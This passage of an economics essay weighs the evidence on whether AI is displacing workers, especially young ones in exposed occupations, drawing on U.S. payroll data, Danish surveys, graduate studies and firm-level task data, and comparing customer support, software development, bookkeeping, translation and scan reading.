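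The pandemic had a large effect on the same occupations. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and it has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall returned the two groups to roughly their 2018 and 2019 positions by November 2022, and the other 17 came after that. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so a correction in technology hiring can't explain the whole pattern.

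Offshoring is harder to rule out. A support job disappears from an American payroll whether it moves from Ohio to Manila or an agent takes it over, and the work easiest to send abroad is often work AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address offshoring indirectly by looking at AI-exposed jobs that people usually can't do from home, such as those of bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Employers can't easily send these jobs abroad, yet employment of young workers in them also grew more slowly than in less exposed jobs. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but it could account for part of the decline in jobs such as software development.

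Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a prominent study that rated about a quarter of U.S. jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. AI exposure ratings could be just as wrong about which jobs people will lose.

Adjusting for education weakens the result more than any of these. The 17.9-point gap falls to 9.1 points after accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which is not statistically significant, after also accounting for interest rates and remote work. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for them may have weakened for other reasons. But AI is good at much of what colleges teach, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect.

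### Studies that find little effect

The most direct contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where AI chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations by December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in these occupations, which include customer support, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent across the 11 occupations.

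Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young workers in exposed occupations, much as in the United States. But employers that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs or hiring more than other employers. This finding is a serious problem for the view that AI caused the decline, because most American studies observe only which occupations are exposed, not which firms use AI.

The Danish data are limited because they end in 2024 and cover chatbots, which mostly assist people, while agents can take over whole tasks. Among the Danish users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other work. Comparing firms could also miss some displacement, because if one firm uses AI to cut its prices, the jobs may disappear at a competitor that never adopted AI.

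The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks at the whole labor market. The lab's first analysis found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Its analysis of October 14, 2026, still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

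The overall labor market can be stable while employment among the youngest workers falls steeply. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford lab's payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Young workers in those occupations therefore held about 4.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. If their employment had grown by 10 percent instead of falling by 11 percent, total employment would be only about 0.9 percent higher. Over nearly four years, other changes in the economy could easily hide a difference of that size.

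Studies of recent graduates disagree more directly. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares college majors and finds that among the most AI-exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) find no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result is the same when they also count as unemployed people who want a job but are not looking for one.

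An accounting graduate who ends up working in a shop earns less but is not unemployed, so both studies could be right about pay. The 5-point fall in employment is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu. Averaging over all graduates may hide a fall in the most exposed majors, and household surveys of a few thousand young people are too small to detect modest changes in those majors.

Evidence on pay is also mixed. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the occupations that use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. The wage effect was largest for the lowest-paid workers and absent for the highest-paid. The payroll records instead show fewer jobs and little change in base pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, lower wages would reduce the saving from replacing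 these workers and delay their displacement.

### From tasks to jobs

Occupational data can't show whether AI took over the tasks it was expected to. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, 2025) come closer by identifying what AI individual firms built. They searched résumés for the employees who developed AI at each firm, used language models to extract what the AI did, and matched each application to the O*NET tasks it resembled. For example, they would match a program that files expense reports to that part of an office worker's job.

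They could then compare two tasks in the same occupation at the same firm in the same year. When a task was one standard deviation more exposed to the firm's own AI, the firm's demand for the related skills fell by 2 percent relative to its demand for other skills. This is unusually direct evidence that AI replaces people at particular tasks. The data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover older AI, such as prediction systems.

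At the same average exposure to AI, occupations fared better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose a support worker and an analyst each have ten tasks. AI can do 30 percent of each of the support worker's tasks, but it can do three of the analyst's tasks entirely and the other seven not at all. Their average exposure is the same, but only the analyst can shift to tasks that AI can't do. Over five years, a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure lowered an occupation's share of employment within a firm by about 14.5 percent, while a similar rise in the concentration of exposure raised it by about 7.5 percent.

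To check that AI was the cause, Hampole and colleagues relied on firms' tendency to hire from the same universities each year. When those universities happened to produce more AI specialists, the firms could build AI more cheaply, whatever was happening to their other jobs. The effects were larger with this method.

Firms aimed their AI most at tasks done by well-paid people, especially those near the 90th percentile of pay. This supports the idea that firms look for large savings, because the measure reflects applications they actually developed. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed occupations, but faster growth at the firms that adopted AI slightly more than offset this decline. Someone who correctly predicts which tasks firms automate may therefore still be wrong about which workers lose their jobs.

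### Five kinds of work

The table compares five kinds of work that AI can do at least in part. National industry accounts report labor costs for whole industries rather than for single tasks. A hospital's accounts, for example, combine scan reading with nursing, drugs and buildings. The entries for labor cost share, volume and the cost of an error are therefore rough judgments based on how people do the work.

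| Kind of work | Labor cost share | Volume and steadiness | Cost of an error | Employment and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | High | Large and constant | Usually low | U.S.: fewer workers aged 22 to 30, more older ones. Denmark: no effect on pay or hours |
| Software development | High | Large, but each task differs | Low if tests catch it, otherwise often high | U.S.: far fewer workers aged 22 to 25, more experienced ones. Denmark: no effect on pay or hours |
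| Bookkeeping | High | Steady, but divided among many small firms | Moderate | U.S.: no separate figures. Denmark: no effect on accountants' pay or hours |
| Translation | High | Constant for large clients, occasional for small ones | Low for a product review, high for a contract | Not among the occupations tracked separately |
| Reading medical scans | High for the reading, low for the whole scan | Large and steady in hospitals | Very high | Not among the occupations tracked separately |

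The U.S. entries come from the Stanford dashboard, which tracks a few occupations separately, and the Danish entries come from Humlum and Vestergaard, whose data end in 2024. Someone applying the simplest form of the hypothesis without seeing the last column would put customer support first and scan reading close behind. Bookkeeping would go early at large firms and later at small ones. Software development would come near the end because programmers rarely do the same task twice.

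**Customer support** fits the order best. Pay is most of the cost, calls and messages arrive all day, and an agent that works for one customer can work for thousands. A wrong answer often leads to nothing worse than a second call. Hampole and colleagues use a customer service chatbot as their example of AI that affects most of a job's tasks at once, which leaves workers few other tasks to move to. But language models are also good at answering questions in writing, so support would be near the front under the rival view too.

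**Software development** fits the simple hypothesis poorly. Developers' work is much less repetitive than support work, yet the Stanford lab describes the fall in employment as large for the youngest developers and only noticeable for the youngest support staff. A version based on setup cost fits better, because connecting an agent to a firm's code once prepares it for thousands of different tasks. The rival view explains the case at least as well and more simply, since AI is unusually good at programming.

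**Bookkeeping** could provide a clearer test because firms of every size need the same work done. If setup costs matter, large firms should automate it years before small ones. The evidence so far is limited. Danish accountants had not lost pay or hours by the end of 2024, but accountants do more varied work than bookkeeping clerks. In the United States, bookkeeping clerks are in a group of AI-exposed office jobs where employment of young workers has grown slowly, but the group also includes tellers and receptionists.

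Translation would help to distinguish the effect of AI's ability from the effect of how much harm a mistake does. A contract and a product review can be equally easy to translate, and the translator's pay is nearly the whole cost of both. If translators lost the reviews first and kept the contracts, the harm from a mistake would explain the difference, because labor cost share and AI's ability would be about the same for both.

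**Reading medical scans** has a high or low labor share depending on how the task is defined. Suppose a scan costs $400, of which the radiologist receives $60. Labor is nearly all of the cost of reading the scan, but the radiologist's pay is only 15 percent of the cost of the whole scan. The narrower definition is the right one for deciding whether to automate, because the hospital pays for the scanner either way. By that definition, the work is labor-heavy, steady and well paid.

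The cost of errors could still keep radiologists in the job. If AI cost $1 a scan but missed one more serious illness per thousand scans than a radiologist, and each miss cost $100,000, the extra misses would cost an average of $100 a scan, more than the $59 saved. The simple hypothesis leaves out the cost of errors, as does the simplest form of the rival view if it treats AI as able to read scans once it is roughly as accurate as a radiologist.

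### Where ability explains the order better

Home health aides and stock clerks, who are not in the table, are a clearer problem for a ranking by labor cost share. Pay is a large part of the cost of their work, and demand for it is steady, but the Stanford dashboard shows no sign that AI has displaced either group. Employment of home health aides has grown most among the youngest workers, and employment of stock clerks has little relationship to age. Both jobs are largely physical, so a firm can't consider the savings from automating them until machines can do tasks such as lifting boxes or bathing patients.

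The difference between age groups also favors the rival view. Employment fell among the young, even though labor is about the same share of the cost whether a junior or a senior developer writes the program. Senior developers usually earn more, so firms trying to save the most pay per hour would have reason to automate their work first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at knowledge people can learn from books than at judgment they gain from experience. In their data, employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on experience, and this held after they adjusted for education.

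Firms might cut junior jobs first, even if AI could do some senior work, because not hiring a beginner is cheaper than dismissing an existing employee. Juniors also tend to handle the most routine tasks, which have the highest volume. A defender of the cost hypothesis could raise both points, and both are plausible, but they concern hiring costs and how firms divide work between staff, not labor's share of a task's cost.

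Five cases are too few to establish whether the predicted order fits, and these five can hardly test labor cost share because it is high in all of them. A proper comparison would include tasks with a low share, such as placing online advertisements. Only customer support and software development have separate U.S. employment trends, and a random guess would put two cases in the right order half the time. If all five had dates of displacement, a random guess would get the full order right only once in 120 tries. Even then, a ranking by cost and a ranking by ability could both match the dates if they gave the same order.

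Comparing firms of different sizes would be more informative. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample, but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. If setup costs discourage small firms from using AI, displacement should be more visible in ADP's sample, which contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, than in the whole country. That could explain some of the difference, but the samples also differ in other ways, including their mix of industries. To test the explanation, the payroll researchers would need to divide their own data by firm size. They could then check whether employment of young support workers fell first at the employers with the most calls to answer.
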